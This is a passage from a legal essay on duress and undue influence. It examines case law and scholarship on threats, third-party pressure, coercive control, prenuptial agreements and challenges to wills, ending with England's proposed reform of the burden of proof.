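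Other kinds of duress require a stronger causal link. In English cases of economic duress, the pressure must have been a "significant cause" of the agreement, and under the Restatement the threat must have contributed substantially to the victim's decision. The American test is subjective. If an easily frightened seller gives in to a threat of poisoning that no reasonable person would believe, she can undo the sale. Courts in some older cases asked whether the threat would have moved a brave man, or a man of ordinary firmness. The drafters of the Restatement rejected that standard as vague and impracticable, and observed that timid people most need protection.

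Courts can still use circumstantial evidence to decide whether a threat worked, such as whether the victim had disinterested advice and how much time passed between the threat and the agreement. A bank can suggest that the victim get advice and can allow time before she signs. But if she goes home each evening to the man who threatened her, he may threaten her again during the delay.

### Whether she had a way out

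The Restatement requires that the victim had no reasonable alternative, which depends on what would help her in practice. A buyer whose supplier threatens to withhold goods unless she pays more has an alternative if she can get them elsewhere. A victim can often go to court instead of giving in, but a lawsuit is too slow for an owner who urgently needs a machine back from a repairer. The official commentary adds that a lawsuit may not be a reasonable alternative if the threat could have emotional consequences. A frightened partner could in theory seek a court order or call the police, but that doesn't defeat her claim if neither would give her effective relief.

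Kiener and Patterson think the requirement is mistaken. They imagine a manufacturer that urgently needs a part to fulfil a government contract. Its regular supplier has the part but demands five times the usual price. Paying would be about as damaging as missing the deadline, so the manufacturer could reasonably refuse, but they argue that the supplier still coerces it. They use the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between coercive pressure, which is the difference between the harm of refusing and the harm of complying, and coercive burden, which is the sum of the two harms. In their example, the pressure is moderate and the burden is heavy.

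The distinction is useful, but the example is less convincing. An English court would probably call the supplier's demand hard bargaining, since the supplier threatens only not to sell. The manufacturer also may not have had a "reasonable alternative" in the legal sense, even if refusing would have been rational, because a court could find both options unreasonable. Kiener and Patterson themselves cite *Austin Instrument v Loral*, in which a supplier threatened to stop deliveries that its customer needed for a government contract. New York's highest court found duress because the customer had no reasonable alternative to paying more.

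### Why courts gave up the "overborne will"

A person who gives in to a threat usually still makes a choice. A woman who hands over her purse at gunpoint has compared losing her money with losing her life, and has chosen sensibly. So it is usually inaccurate to say, as judges used to, that the threat has overborne the victim's will. In 1926 the US Supreme Court still described the victim as someone deprived of free will.

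Patrick Atiyah, an English contract scholar, criticized the theory in a 1982 article. Kiener and Patterson quote his observation that "duress is not inconsistent with act and will". He thought the important questions were which threats people may make, and when a victim may reopen a matter she seemed to have settled by giving in. The two dissenting judges in *Barton* had already taken a similar view. They wrote that people in business often act under overwhelming pressure, and that having no choice in that sense does not negate consent in law. The pressure must also be of a kind the law regards as illegitimate.

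American courts still use the old language when they say that a victim with no reasonable alternative had no free will. This language could mislead a clerk into looking for signs of a broken will, such as confusion or hesitation. But a woman who has decided that moving the money is safer than refusing may give her instructions calmly.

### Telling a threat from an offer

In *Stepping Out of the Morass of Duress Cases*, Kostritsky contrasts the overborne-will theory with a "moral baseline" approach. The baseline is needed because the same proposal can look like a threat or an offer, depending on where the person starts. Roughly, a threat makes her worse off than that starting point if she refuses, and an offer makes her better off if she accepts.

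The philosopher Robert Nozick examined this problem in his 1969 essay *Coercion*. He imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. The proposal is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should be beating the slave. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, which here makes the proposal a threat. Wertheimer, in a 1987 book also called *Coercion*, relied more consistently on a moral baseline. He argued that a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the person worse off than she has a right to be.

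Suppose a man took his partner's bank card months ago and now says she can have it back if she moves her savings into his account. If the baseline is their recent life together, he is offering her something. But the card is hers, so by the moral baseline he is threatening to keep it from her. An abuser shouldn't be able to turn his threats into offers by mistreating someone for long enough.

The case is harder if he has been paying her rent and says he will stop unless she moves the money. Whether this is a threat depends on whether he owes her that support. A clerk who overheard the whole conversation might still be unable to tell, because the moral baseline separates threats from offers only for someone who already has a view about what the couple owe each other.

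In *Why does duress undermine consent?*, Dougherty (2019) compares two cases in which the pressure is equal. A man named Uncool wants to get into a nightclub's VIP area. In *Boycott*, he tells the owner that he will stop coming if she keeps him out, which would cost the club $1,000 in profit. In *Slander*, he says he will instead spread false rumors, which would cost the club the same amount. The club is in financial trouble, so the owner lets him in in both cases. Dougherty judges that her consent is valid in *Boycott* but invalid in *Slander*, although she acts just as voluntarily in both.

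The two cases are persuasive together because the owner has the same money at stake in both and the same reason to give in. Uncool is free to take his business elsewhere, but he has no right to lie about her. Dougherty explains the difference roughly as follows: consent given to avoid a penalty is normally invalid if the person has a legitimate complaint about how the penalty was used to influence her. The owner has such a complaint when Uncool threatens to spread rumors, but not when he threatens a boycott.

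A woman's partner might pressure her to move her savings by threatening to leave her or to tell her employer a damaging lie. She may dread his leaving far more, but he is entitled to end the relationship, and a court would probably not treat that threat alone as duress. The strength of her fear therefore can't show by itself whether her consent counts.

### What disqualifies the person who made the threat

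Kiener and Patterson use *Boycott* and *Slander* to argue that duress is a fault in the person who applies the pressure. They start from the early modern contract theorist Samuel Pufendorf, who held that certain wrongs make a person unfit to acquire a right. Claiming a contractual right means telling a particular person that she owes you something. On their account, you have the authority to make that claim only if you respected her ability to make up her own mind when you obtained her consent. If you threatened her, you lack that authority and can't rely on her consent, even though she gave it, much as a police officer who tortures a suspect can't use the confession.

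This account explains why duress makes a contract voidable. The victim can affirm the contract, which restores the other party's authority, or have it set aside. She can't have it set aside if she had adequate legal remedies and didn't use them. The relationship between the parties determines which remedies are adequate and how much pressure is too much. Companies are allowed to bargain hard with each other and should know how to use the courts, while a trustee may lose the right to rely on a beneficiary's consent after only mild persuasion.

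Kiener and Patterson's theory is less clear about a recipient who threatened nobody. They don't discuss threats by a third party, and the fault they identify lies in how someone obtained consent. Read strictly, their theory would let an innocent bank enforce a guarantee that a husband had extorted from his wife. It might be extended to stop a bank that knows about the threat from enforcing the guarantee, because taking it anyway would show little respect for the wife's ability to decide. They come closest to discussing third-party pressure when they turn to fiduciaries, such as trustees, whom the law requires to protect someone else's interests. They expect a fiduciary to guard that person's decisions against outside influence as well as to refrain from pressuring her.

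Even that extension would cover only people who want to claim something from the woman. A clerk who carries out a transfer, or an AI assistant that drafts the instruction, isn't asserting a right against her. Kiener and Patterson can explain why her partner may not keep the money, but they don't settle whether the clerk should send it. Philosophers who write about third-party coercion address that question directly.

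### When someone else made the threat

The American rule that Martin describes on pressure from a third party is in section 175(2) of the Restatement. It protects a party who acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the duress, and gave value or materially relied on the deal. In two of the section's illustrations, a man threatens a landowner until she agrees to sell to a buyer unconnected to him. The contract stands if the buyer promises in good faith to pay the price, because a promise of payment counts as value, but she can undo the sale if the buyer learns of the threat before making that promise.

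A buyer who cares only about getting the land would therefore rather not ask questions. The words "reason to know" limit this incentive, since a buyer who ignores clear signs of duress also loses protection. The English rule for guarantees goes further by requiring banks to take precautions even when they see no such signs. Section 175 requires no such precautions, so the recipient has to judge what the signs mean. The exception also doesn't protect a buyer who is legally responsible for the threat because the man who made it was acting as the buyer's agent.

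People who receive something for nothing have a weaker claim to it. If the woman's partner forced her to promise her savings to his brother, who gave nothing in return, the brother could hold her to the promise only if he had materially relied on it before he had reason to know about the threat.

### Fear without a threat

According to the Restatement's commentary, a court may infer an unspoken threat from conduct, and past events often imply one. If a man has hit his partner for refusing him money, his next request may carry a threat of further violence even if he asks politely. A court can't recognize that threat without knowing about the earlier violence, and a bank clerk normally doesn't know about it.

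Dougherty describes two cases that are harder to fit into a test built around threats. In *Warning*, a man knows that he will lose control and smash someone's glasses if she doesn't let him pinch her, and he tells her so out of concern for her. In *Reputation*, he says nothing, but she hears from a reliable source that he smashes the glasses of people who refuse him, so she lets him pinch her. Dougherty thinks that her consent is invalid in both cases, even though the man need not have meant to influence her. A court could perhaps find an implied threat in *Warning*, but it would struggle to identify when he made one in *Reputation*.

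Coercive control, a continuing pattern of isolation, monitoring and threats within a close relationship, can produce the same kind of fear. A woman may have learned that refusing her partner leads to days of silence or hours of questions about her spending. Neither is necessarily a crime or a tort, and he may never have linked either one to this transfer. She may even suggest the transfer herself, because she knows what he wants and hopes to avoid another bad week. If the clerk asks whether anyone has threatened her, she can truthfully answer no.

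## Testing for abuse of trust and dependence: undue influence

A woman who has learned not to refuse her partner may be unable to point to any threat, which makes duress hard to prove. She may still have a claim for undue influence, because for that claim the court looks at the relationship as well as at what he said or did.

Lord Nicholls described two forms of undue influence in *Etridge*. One is overt improper pressure, such as an unlawful threat, and he accepted that this now overlaps a good deal with duress. The other arises when one person has acquired influence over another and takes unfair advantage of it. This second form may involve no overt pressure that a witness could describe. A person who relies on another to look after her affairs may agree to whatever he proposes, and he betrays her trust by proposing what suits him.

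He thought no single phrase covered every relationship of this kind. Some involve trust, reliance or dependence, while others involve domination or control, so a woman who fears her partner and doesn't trust him can still be under his influence.

The Privy Council restated the law in *Nature Resorts Ltd v First Citizens Bank Ltd* (2022), in a passage reproduced in *Undue Influence (Collatory Case)* (Hill, 2024). Lord Briggs and Lord Burrows thought illegitimate threats now belong under duress. They described undue influence as a single concept, in which one person, because of her relationship with another, enters a transaction without exercising a free judgment independent of that other person. They treated "actual" and "presumed" undue influence, which lawyers often distinguish, as different ways of proving the same thing.

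### The gift to the sisterhood

The leading case on the second form is *Allcard v. Skinner*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1887. The Spectator reported the trial that February. Miss Allcard, a wealthy merchant's daughter, had entered an Anglican sisterhood in 1871 and given it everything she then owned. She left in 1879 and later sued to recover the money. The evidence showed that she was unusually intelligent and had taken good advice, though not from a lawyer.

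She would have passed any test of whether she understood the gift. But she had made it while bound by the sisterhood's rules of poverty and obedience, and the appeal judges thought she could have reclaimed what remained of the money when she left. She lost because two of the three held that she had waited too long to claim it.

English courts still use the test from Lindley LJ's judgment. If someone makes a small gift to a person who has influence over them, the giver must prove that the recipient used that influence to get it. But if the gift is too large to be explained by friendship, family ties, charity or other ordinary motives, the recipient has to justify it.

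### How the proof works

The House of Lords built on this test in *Etridge*. Someone who alleges undue influence has to prove it. She can do so directly, with evidence of what the other person did, or rely on an evidential presumption, an inference from proved facts that stands unless the other side rebuts it.

She must first show a relationship of influence, usually from its history, for example by proving that she left him to manage her finances. In a few relationships the law assumes influence and allows no argument about it. Lord Nicholls listed parent and child, guardian and ward, trustee and beneficiary, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient, and the Privy Council's list includes a spiritual adviser and follower. The law assumes only that the doctor has influence over the patient, not that he has misused it.

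Marriage is not on the list. Lord Nicholls took the reason from the Australian judge Dixon, who explained in 1939 that the courts knew how much influence husbands often had, but that a wife may naturally give her husband a large benefit out of affection. It would be unusual for a patient to do the same for her doctor. A wife can still prove that she trusted her husband with their money, and the court will take into account the opportunities this gave him to abuse her trust.

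She must then show that the transaction calls for explanation, meaning that the relationship doesn't readily account for it. Without this requirement, Lord Nicholls said, courts would presume undue influence behind every child's birthday present to a parent and every client's agreement to pay a solicitor's reasonable fees. For some years, judges had instead asked whether the transaction was to her "manifest disadvantage". That question worked for large gifts, but it confused them when a wife guaranteed the debts of a business that supported the family. Lord Nicholls dropped the phrase and went back to Lindley LJ's test.

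The savings transfer described earlier probably calls for explanation, because it would leave the woman with no money under her own control, and a couple saving for a house could use a joint account instead.

If she proves both points, the partner has to produce evidence to counter the inference. Lord Nicholls compared this to negligence cases in which an accident is itself evidence that somebody was careless. The court weighs all the evidence at the end of the trial, and she still has to persuade it. She can also win without the presumption, because a transaction that looks ordinary may be the result of undue influence, but she then needs other evidence.

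To rebut the inference, her partner must show that she made up her own mind, usually by proving that she had competent, fully informed advice from someone independent, most obviously a lawyer. The Privy Council has said that such advice is neither necessary nor conclusive. In *Nature Resorts*, Mr Dankou, the main shareholder of a company that had mortgaged its land, tried to undo the mortgage by alleging that a lawyer had unduly influenced him. He hadn't taken independent advice, but he was an experienced businessman who would have understood the deal, and his company lost.

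Lord Nicholls said that "the greater the disadvantage", the "more cogent" the explanation has to be. A vague remark about sharing expenses might account for a transfer of £500, but not for a transfer of her life savings.

A clerk can use much of this reasoning, including the sliding scale. But while a court can test the partner's account against the woman's, the clerk will usually hear the explanation from the woman, and her partner may have told her what to say.

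Lord Nicholls also warned judges not to treat ordinary married life as undue influence. Some exaggeration is natural when a husband who needs a loan describes his business. But if his wife relies on him to make the major financial decisions, he owes her candour and fairness. He abuses his influence if he puts his own interests first when deciding for both of them.

### The teacher who hadn't slept

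English courts usually begin with the relationship between the parties. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), however, the California Court of Appeal applied undue influence to a dispute between an employer and an employee in which it saw no special relationship of trust.

Police arrested Donald Odorizzi, an elementary school teacher, in June 1964 on charges of homosexual activity. He resigned the next day. According to his complaint, he had been questioned and released on bail, and had gone 40 hours without sleep, when the district superintendent and his school principal came to his apartment. They told him that they were trying to help him and there was no time to consult a lawyer. They said the district would dismiss him and publicize the arrest unless he resigned immediately, but that if he resigned, the matter would stay quiet and he could still find teaching work elsewhere.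 The criminal charges were dismissed in July. The district refused to take him back, and the trial court dismissed his lawsuit.

The appeal court agreed that he had no case for duress, because the officials had a legal right and duty to start dismissal proceedings. It also held that employment doesn't by itself create a relationship of trust, especially when the two sides are negotiating its end. But it found that he had described undue influence, which it defined as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment".

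This kind of undue influence has two elements, a person who is unusually susceptible and pressure that is excessive. The susceptibility can be temporary and can come from exhaustion or grief. The court thought that one element could make up for the other, so that ordinary pressure on a very weak person and extraordinary pressure on a normal one are equally unfair. It listed seven signs that often accompany excessive pressure:

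1. The discussion takes place at an unusual or inappropriate time.
2. The parties complete the transaction in an unusual place.
3. The stronger side insists on finishing at once.
4. It puts extreme emphasis on the bad consequences of delay.
5. Several people work on one person.
6. That person has no adviser of his own.
7. The stronger side tells him that there is no time to consult one.

Several of these signs together may be enough, but one alone is not. Most of them are easy to recognize in the older cases the court drew on. In one, a Michigan real estate broker arrived at a landowner's house at one in the morning with four other people. He told her that an airport deal would fall through unless she signed a commission agreement there and then. In another, four in-laws persuaded a pregnant widow to sign away her share of her husband's estate a day or two after his burial.

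The judges also described how the district could have avoided the problem. The superintendent could have waited a day or two, called Odorizzi to the office during working hours, explained the proceedings and the option of resigning, and told him he was free to consult a lawyer, think it over that night and return with his decision the next day. He would have received the same bad news, but with time to consider it. The court decided only whether his allegations, if true, amounted to a case, and expressed no view on whether he should win.

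The list is useful to anyone who receives a request, because some of the signs may appear in the request itself. Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant late at night to draft her resignation, and adds that her manager needs it within the hour and has told her not to involve a lawyer. That resembles *Odorizzi* quite closely. But someone who has had enough of a bad job may also write her resignation at midnight and want it done quickly, so the manager's instruction about the lawyer is stronger evidence of undue influence than the late hour.

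European data-protection law is stricter with employers. A person's consent to the use of her data must be freely given. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, considered it unlikely that employees can refuse their employer without fearing some harm. It therefore advised employers not to rely on consent in most cases. In one of its exceptions, a film crew is working in part of an office, and employees can validly agree to appear if those who refuse get equivalent desks elsewhere in the building during filming.

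The California court asked for evidence about the particular employee, whereas the European regulators start from the imbalance of power in employment generally. Their stricter approach causes fewer problems because an employer that can't rely on consent often has another lawful basis for using the data, such as a legal obligation to keep payroll records. But if the law presumed that employees could rarely resign freely, they would find it harder to leave. A useful question in either setting, drawn from the film crew example, is what would happen to the employee if she said no. The bank in *Burch* might have asked the same question before accepting a junior employee's guarantee.

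### The agreement before the wedding

In *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017), the High Court of Australia found undue influence even though the weaker party had excellent advice. Mr Kennedy (both names are pseudonyms) was a 67-year-old property developer worth at least $18 million when he met Ms Thorne online in 2006. She was 36, came from Eastern Europe, was living in the Middle East and had no substantial assets. He told her early on that if they married she would have to "sign paper", because his money was for his children. She moved to Australia to live with him, and they set the wedding for 30 September 2007.

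About eleven days before the wedding, he told her they were going to see solicitors and that the wedding would not go ahead unless she signed an agreement. Her parents and sister had already flown in at his expense. The next day he waited in the car while an independent solicitor showed her the terms. If the couple separated within three years, she would get nothing. If they separated later without having children, she would get $50,000, which the solicitor called "piteously small". The solicitor urged her not to sign, and Ms Thorne understood her to mean that it was the worst agreement the solicitor had ever seen. She signed it four days before the wedding and signed a nearly identical agreement that November. The marriage lasted just under four years.

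The trial judge set both agreements aside. She relied on a combination of six things:

- the couple's financial inequality;
- Ms Thorne's lack of permanent status in Australia;
- her reliance on Mr Kennedy "for all things";
- her attachment to the relationship and hope of having a child;
- her emotional preparation for the marriage;
- the public nature of the wedding.

If the relationship ended, the judge wrote, she would have "No job, no visa, no home, no place, no community."

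An appeal court reversed this decision, finding the agreements fair because Ms Thorne had known from the start that his wealth was for his children, and her only concern was what would happen if he died first. The High Court restored the trial judge's result. It pointed out that Ms Thorne had known she would have to sign something but had not expected terms this harsh.

All seven judges ruled in her favor, and five of them found undue influence. Courts once presumed undue influence between engaged couples, but the five judges thought people now get engaged in too wide a variety of circumstances for that, so they relied on the evidence about this couple. They held that undue influence must seriously reduce a person's ability to judge for herself, but needn't make her an automaton. Unlike in duress, the pressure doesn't have to be illegitimate. Mr Kennedy was free to call off the wedding, so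 his ultimatum might not have counted as duress, but it was still evidence that she couldn't decide freely.

The solicitor's advice also became evidence in her favor. Courts normally treat good advice as a sign that the client made up her own mind. Here the judges inferred that she had not acted freely, because she signed an agreement she knew was terrible. This reasoning could easily go too far, since people are entitled to ignore their lawyers, but here the terms were grossly unreasonable even for a prenuptial agreement.

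Inequality alone would be a poor test. In a submission to the Australian Law Reform Commission (2019), the legal scholar Sharon Thompson wrote that the parties to such agreements almost always have unequal power, and that one of them usually wants the agreement more. If she is right, a rule against inequality would catch nearly all such agreements. The High Court listed more specific factors for judges to consider, including whether the terms were open to negotiation, whether anyone threatened to end the relationship, and whether there was time to think about the advice. *Odorizzi* in effect includes the last of these among its signs.

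### Whether a doctrine about transactions can see a pattern

Ms Thorne's dependence on Mr Kennedy built up over months. Coercive control also builds up gradually, although nobody found that Mr Kennedy had subjected her to it. The sociologist Evan Stark popularized the term "coercive control" in a 2007 book, where he argued that the law dealt with assaults one at a time and so missed how an abuser takes away his partner's liberty.

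Parliament responded to this kind of concern in section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015, which made it an offence in England and Wales to engage repeatedly or continuously in controlling or coercive behaviour towards a partner or family member. The behaviour must have a serious effect on the victim, and the offender must know, or ought to know, that it will. The effect is serious if the victim fears on at least two occasions that the offender will use violence against them. It is also serious if the victim suffers alarm or distress that substantially disrupts their usual daily life, so the offence can be committed without violence or threats of it.

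The offence punishes the pattern, but civil courts decide whether a guarantee or transfer she made during it is binding, and they examine one transaction at a time.

Undue influence is a better test for abuse of trust and dependence than duress, because a victim of duress has to identify a threat, while a judge considering undue influence can look at years of a relationship. The High Court quoted an earlier Australian judgment that called for "a scrutiny of the exact relations established between the parties". It also accepted that the pressures in such a relationship may reinforce one another. Ms Thorne's lack of money and of a secure visa probably made her more reliant on Mr Kennedy, which may have deepened her attachment to the marriage. The court upheld the trial judge's view that the second agreement continued the first, even though the wedding was over and the deadline had passed.

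The presumption is less helpful when an abuser takes money in small amounts. Suppose a man makes his partner send him £200 every Friday. No single payment calls for explanation, because couples share expenses, but in a year he takes £10,400. Lindley LJ's test for small gifts would require her to prove that he had used his influence, perhaps with messages or witnesses, and if he has isolated her, there may be no witnesses. A court could reasonably treat the payments as one transaction, but somebody has to notice the pattern first. The bank has the whole account history, so it is better placed to do that than an assistant asked to set up a single payment.

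There is also a risk of seeing coercive control in every unequal couple. A woman who lets her husband handle the money, sees few friends and often defers to him may be living under his control, or she may just be shy and dislike paperwork. The difference is largely what happens when she disagrees with him, and a bank normally can't tell that from her requests.

### Her impaired judgment or his exploitation

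Judges and scholars disagree about why courts should intervene in cases of undue influence. In a 1995 essay, Peter Birks and Chin Nyuk Yin argued that the reason is the weaker party's dependence on the other person, which impairs her capacity to judge for herself to a degree they called "serious and exceptional". The other person may have behaved perfectly well. On the rival view, a court intervenes because he exploited her.

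Lord Nicholls's language in *Etridge* supports the second view, since he wrote that undue influence means that "influence has been misused". In 2022 the Privy Council cited Birks and Chin for the opposite point, that undue influence needn't be a civil wrong.

Bigwood (2011), in *Ill-Gotten Contracts in New Zealand*, defends a more careful version of the exploitation view. He argues that the traditional presumption was meant to deter disloyalty by people trusted to look after others' interests. When such a person receives a large benefit, he has had the opportunity and incentive to abuse his position, and what happened in private is very hard to prove. The law therefore presumed that he had abused it unless he proved otherwise. Bigwood accepts that this rule will sometimes go against innocent people, but he thinks the risk is worth taking to protect relationships that depend on trust. He criticizes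 *Etridge* for reducing the presumption to an ordinary inference from evidence, which he thinks leaves vulnerable people less secure.

In a 2006 essay, the Oxford scholar Mindy Chen-Wishart proposed a relational account of undue influence, in which the law upholds the standards of the relationship between the parties. She also looks beyond the weaker party's state of mind, but she doesn't think wrongdoing explains the doctrine.

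The two main views can give different answers. Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others* reports the failed appeal of a woman who had received a gift and stressed that nobody had accused her of wrongdoing. The court explained that it was protecting the giver from the effects of the relationship, as a matter of public policy, and did not need to find a dishonest or wrongful act. In *Hammond v Osborn*, a 2002 judgment published by BAILII, Sir Martin Nourse had complained of "continuing misconceptions" on this point.

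If exploitation were essential, the woman in *Pesticcio* should have kept the gift. Bigwood can partly explain the result as a side effect of a strict rule. But suppose she could prove that she had never abused her position, and that the giver had nevertheless been too dependent on her to think for himself. On Bigwood's account that proof should be a defence, because it shows that the abuse the law guards against didn't happen, whereas on Birks and Chin's account it is irrelevant and she must still return the gift.

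In *Thorne*, one of the seven judges, Gordon J, found that Ms Thorne's judgment was not impaired. She wanted the marriage, understood the agreement, and believed, correctly as Gordon J pointed out, that she had to sign if the wedding was to go ahead. A person with few options may still be able to choose between them, and deep commitment to a relationship is not in itself a loss of will.

Gordon J set the agreements aside for unconscionable conduct instead. This doctrine applies when someone takes unfair advantage of another person's special disadvantage, and it generally requires that the person doing so knew or ought to have known about the disadvantage. Mr Kennedy plainly did, since he had created much of it himself, so the disagreement did not affect the result. If he had reasonably failed to notice how dependent she was, the five judges who found undue influence could still have ruled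 for her, but Gordon J would have had difficulty doing so.

Gordon J's description of Ms Thorne is persuasive, and it fits many people under coercive control. A woman who moves her savings because she would lose her home if she refused may have judged her situation accurately. A clerk who takes undue influence to mean impaired judgment would find nothing wrong, although her partner may be exploiting her. Looking only for misconduct could lead to the opposite mistake when a man gives his house to a kind and honest niece, because he may be so dependent on her that he has never considered saying no.

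## Testing a will after its maker has died

If the man who depends on his niece gives her his house while he is alive, a court may infer undue influence from their relationship and the size of the gift. An English court does not presume this when he leaves her the house in his will, so his other relatives would have to prove that she coerced him. They would have to do so without being able to ask him what happened.

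The maker's death removes the best witness. Relatives may not hear of the will until years after the maker signed it, and a niece who inherits may be the only living person who knows what she and the maker discussed. A judge also has a harder time telling from the gift itself whether someone pressured the maker. People normally leave their property to relatives and to those who looked after them, who are also the people best placed to pressure them. And a will isn't a bargain, so the judge can't compare what the maker gave with what he got for it.

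The niece paid nothing for the house, so the main reason to uphold the will is the man's freedom to leave his property as he likes. If a judge wrongly overturns the will, the man can't make another.

### Persuasion and coercion

Sir James Wilde told the jury in *Hall v Hall* (1868) that "a testator may be led but not driven", the testator being the person making the will. English judges still rely on his direction, which Lord Justice Newey quoted at length in *Rita Rea v Remo Rea & Ors* (2024). Under it, relatives may appeal to the testator's affection, his gratitude for past help, or his pity for someone who might end up poor. They may not overpower his wishes without persuading him, whether by threats or by nagging him until he gives in "for the sake of peace and quiet".

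In *Edwards v Edwards* (2007), Lewison J summarised the law in a list, which Master Clark used again in *Shanaz Karim v Dean Steele & Anor* (2025). Whoever alleges undue influence must prove it, without the help of a presumption. It takes less pressure to coerce someone who is weak or ill, and a "drip drip" approach can be very effective. The judge must not ask whether the will is fair. A will also fails if someone obtained it by fraud, for example by telling the testator lies about a rival.

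This test still refers to an overborne will, despite the objection that people who give in to pressure still make a choice. A judge put the question better in 1885, when he told a jury to consider whether the testator, if he could speak his wishes, would say "this is not my wish, but I must do it".

Even in that form, the test excludes much of the influence that a court would find undue in a lifetime gift. A man who has never considered refusing his niece wouldn't say those words, so a court would probably uphold his will.

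### What circumstantial evidence can prove

Witnesses rarely see the pressure, so people challenging a will usually rely on circumstantial evidence. Anna Rea's 1986 will divided everything equally among her four children. Her daughter Rita moved in to look after her in 2009, after Anna had a heart attack. By December 2015 Anna was 85, used a wheelchair and was hard of hearing. That month she made a new will that left her London house to Rita. Her three sons learned of it after she died the following July.

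The trial judge set the will aside because of eight circumstances taken together. They included Anna's frailty and dependence, Rita's forceful personality, and Rita's booking of the appointment with the solicitor. Two of the sons had stopped helping with Anna's care only days before that appointment, and neither woman told the family about the will. The judge also found that Rita had lied about how the will came about.

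The Court of Appeal restored the will in 2024. Newey considered each circumstance separately and found an innocent explanation for it. Elderly people often ask their children to make appointments, and six years of care gave Anna a good reason to favor Rita. Rita might have lied to hide that she had encouraged her mother to change the will, though such encouragement is legal. Coercion had to be more probable than any other explanation, and Newey thought persuasion was at least as likely.

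Several facts that are each weak evidence of coercion may be strong evidence together, so it is risky to consider them only one at a time. Newey said that even the combination wasn't enough, and the independent witnesses are the best reason to agree with him. Anna told both her solicitor and her doctor, with Rita out of the room, that she wanted Rita to have the house. At the first meeting with the solicitor, which Rita attended, Anna rejected several of Rita's suggestions. At the second, without Rita, she changed the draft so that all four children would share the rest of her estate. A friend of Rita's who lived with them called Anna "not a push-over".

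Newey's other argument is weaker. He thought judges should commonly treat coercion as inherently improbable, because people who hope to inherit are more likely to rely on affection, gratitude or persuasion. That is plausible, but he gave no figures. He also quoted Baroness Hale's warning about this kind of reasoning: an animal in Regent's Park is probably a dog, unless someone sees it next to the open door of the lions' enclosure. A judge needs to know how common coercion is in cases like the one in court, and its rarity among wills in general is a poor guide to that.

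In *Karim*, circumstantial evidence was enough to establish undue influence. Sheila Carter was frail and terrified of being alone. In November 2013, while in hospital, she met John Quinn, who was visiting his daughter there. Fifteen months later she signed a will leaving him everything. Clark had no direct evidence of pressure but listed sixteen facts that pointed to it. Quinn had isolated Sheila from her former carer and her old friends. In her care home she refused to eat unless he fed her. About £27,000 in cash left her account while he was the only person in regular contact with her. His wife made the first call to the will-writing firm, and Sheila gave her instructions by telephone with Quinn beside her. A year after she signed the will, a hospital note recorded that she had changed her mind within 30 minutes and that its writer suspected Quinn of coercing her.

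Sheila had capacity and understood the will, but Clark found that Quinn had obtained it through both pressure and fraud. Quinn never defended the claim, so the case is a limited guide to how much circumstantial evidence would defeat a beneficiary who did.

Anna and Sheila were both frail. Each depended on the person who gained from her will and relied on that person's household to arrange it. The clearest difference is that Anna discussed her will alone with people who had no stake in it, while Sheila, as far as the evidence showed, never did. The Gazette's *Wills and undue influence* describes a similar failing in the case of a Mrs Jones, who signed her will without a lawyer or doctor involved. The judge held that Ceri Jones, who had distanced her from family and friends, had overcome her volition.

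A private conversation can mislead, though. In 2014 a solicitor saw Sheila about a different matter, alone for part of the time, and recorded no sign that Quinn was persuading her to take action against her carer. Clark found that many of the complaints Sheila made to that solicitor conflicted with the other evidence.

Families sometimes try to preserve the testator's own account. In *Priti Patel v Nicholas O'Sullivan & Ors*, a son had filmed his mother four days before she signed her will and again shortly afterwards. According to Machins' *High Court Upholds Will Challenge Defence*, she said on camera that nobody had forced her. The judge upheld the will, but he also had evidence from her solicitor, relatives and friends. A film alone would be weaker evidence, because a frightened mother might say the same thing to a son who was filming her.

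### The proposal to shift the burden

The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms to the government, thinks undue influence is too hard to prove in England and Wales. Its report *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) recommends that courts be able to infer undue influence when the evidence gives reasonable grounds for suspicion. A judge would have to consider any relationship of influence, what the suspected person did in connection with the will, and the circumstances in which the testator made it. If the judge drew the inference, the person relying on the will would have to show, on the balance of probabilities, that the testator had acted freely.

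On that wording, if the evidence were evenly balanced, the person relying on the will would lose, rather than the challenger as at present. A judge might well have found reasonable grounds for suspicion in the eight circumstances of *Rea*, and Rita would then have had to prove that she hadn't coerced her mother. With the solicitor and the doctor supporting her, she might still have won. But a daughter whose mother had written a will at home could lose even if she had done nothing wrong.

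The Law Commission's reason is that the pressure usually happens in private, and the person suspected of it is best able to explain what happened. Phil Collins, a partner at a law firm, argues in *Could undue influence claims have more chance of success* (Today's Wills and Probate) that moving the burden of proof would matter more than the power to infer. Judges already draw inferences from circumstances, and he doesn't think this has made claims succeed more often.

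Some lawyers have doubts about the reform. The firm Mills & Reeve expects that a lower test could greatly increase the number of allegations. It also says that people often don't pursue suspected cases because the current burden is so high, so some of the extra claims would presumably be well founded. An earlier version of the reform, a presumption that would apply in certain circumstances, drew criticism in 2017. The New Law Journal reported that one contributor, McDonagh, found it "very difficult to see what could be achieved" by it.

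The change could also be hard on honest carers. A son who moves in with his sick father nearly always gains some influence over him and probably books his appointments too. If judges treated those facts as reasonable grounds for suspicion, children who had helped a great deal would have more to prove than those who hadn't.

The government has not yet decided whether to accept the proposal on undue influence. In February, the Ministry of Justice's *Report on the implementation of Law Commission recommendations* (2026) set the condition that reform must not compromise existing freedoms or safeguards. Westminster Brief's *Modernising Wills* (2026) records that in June the justice minister, Sarah Sackman, told the House of Commons that the government would respond "in due course". On 25 November, Rose (2026) reported in *Minister drops major hint on allowing electronic wills* that Sackman had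 promised a formal response "as soon as possible". Her encouraging remarks were mostly about electronic wills and give little idea of what will happen to the proposal on undue influence.

Even a better test for wills wouldn't stop people who exploit someone to inherit without a will. In England and Wales, marriage automatically cancels an existing will. If the person dies without making a new one, the surviving spouse inherits most or all of the estate. The Law Commission wants to abolish automatic cancellation because it may encourage people to marry someone vulnerable for their money. The victim may not know that the old will is no longer valid, or may no longer have the capacity to make another.

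### The American presumptions

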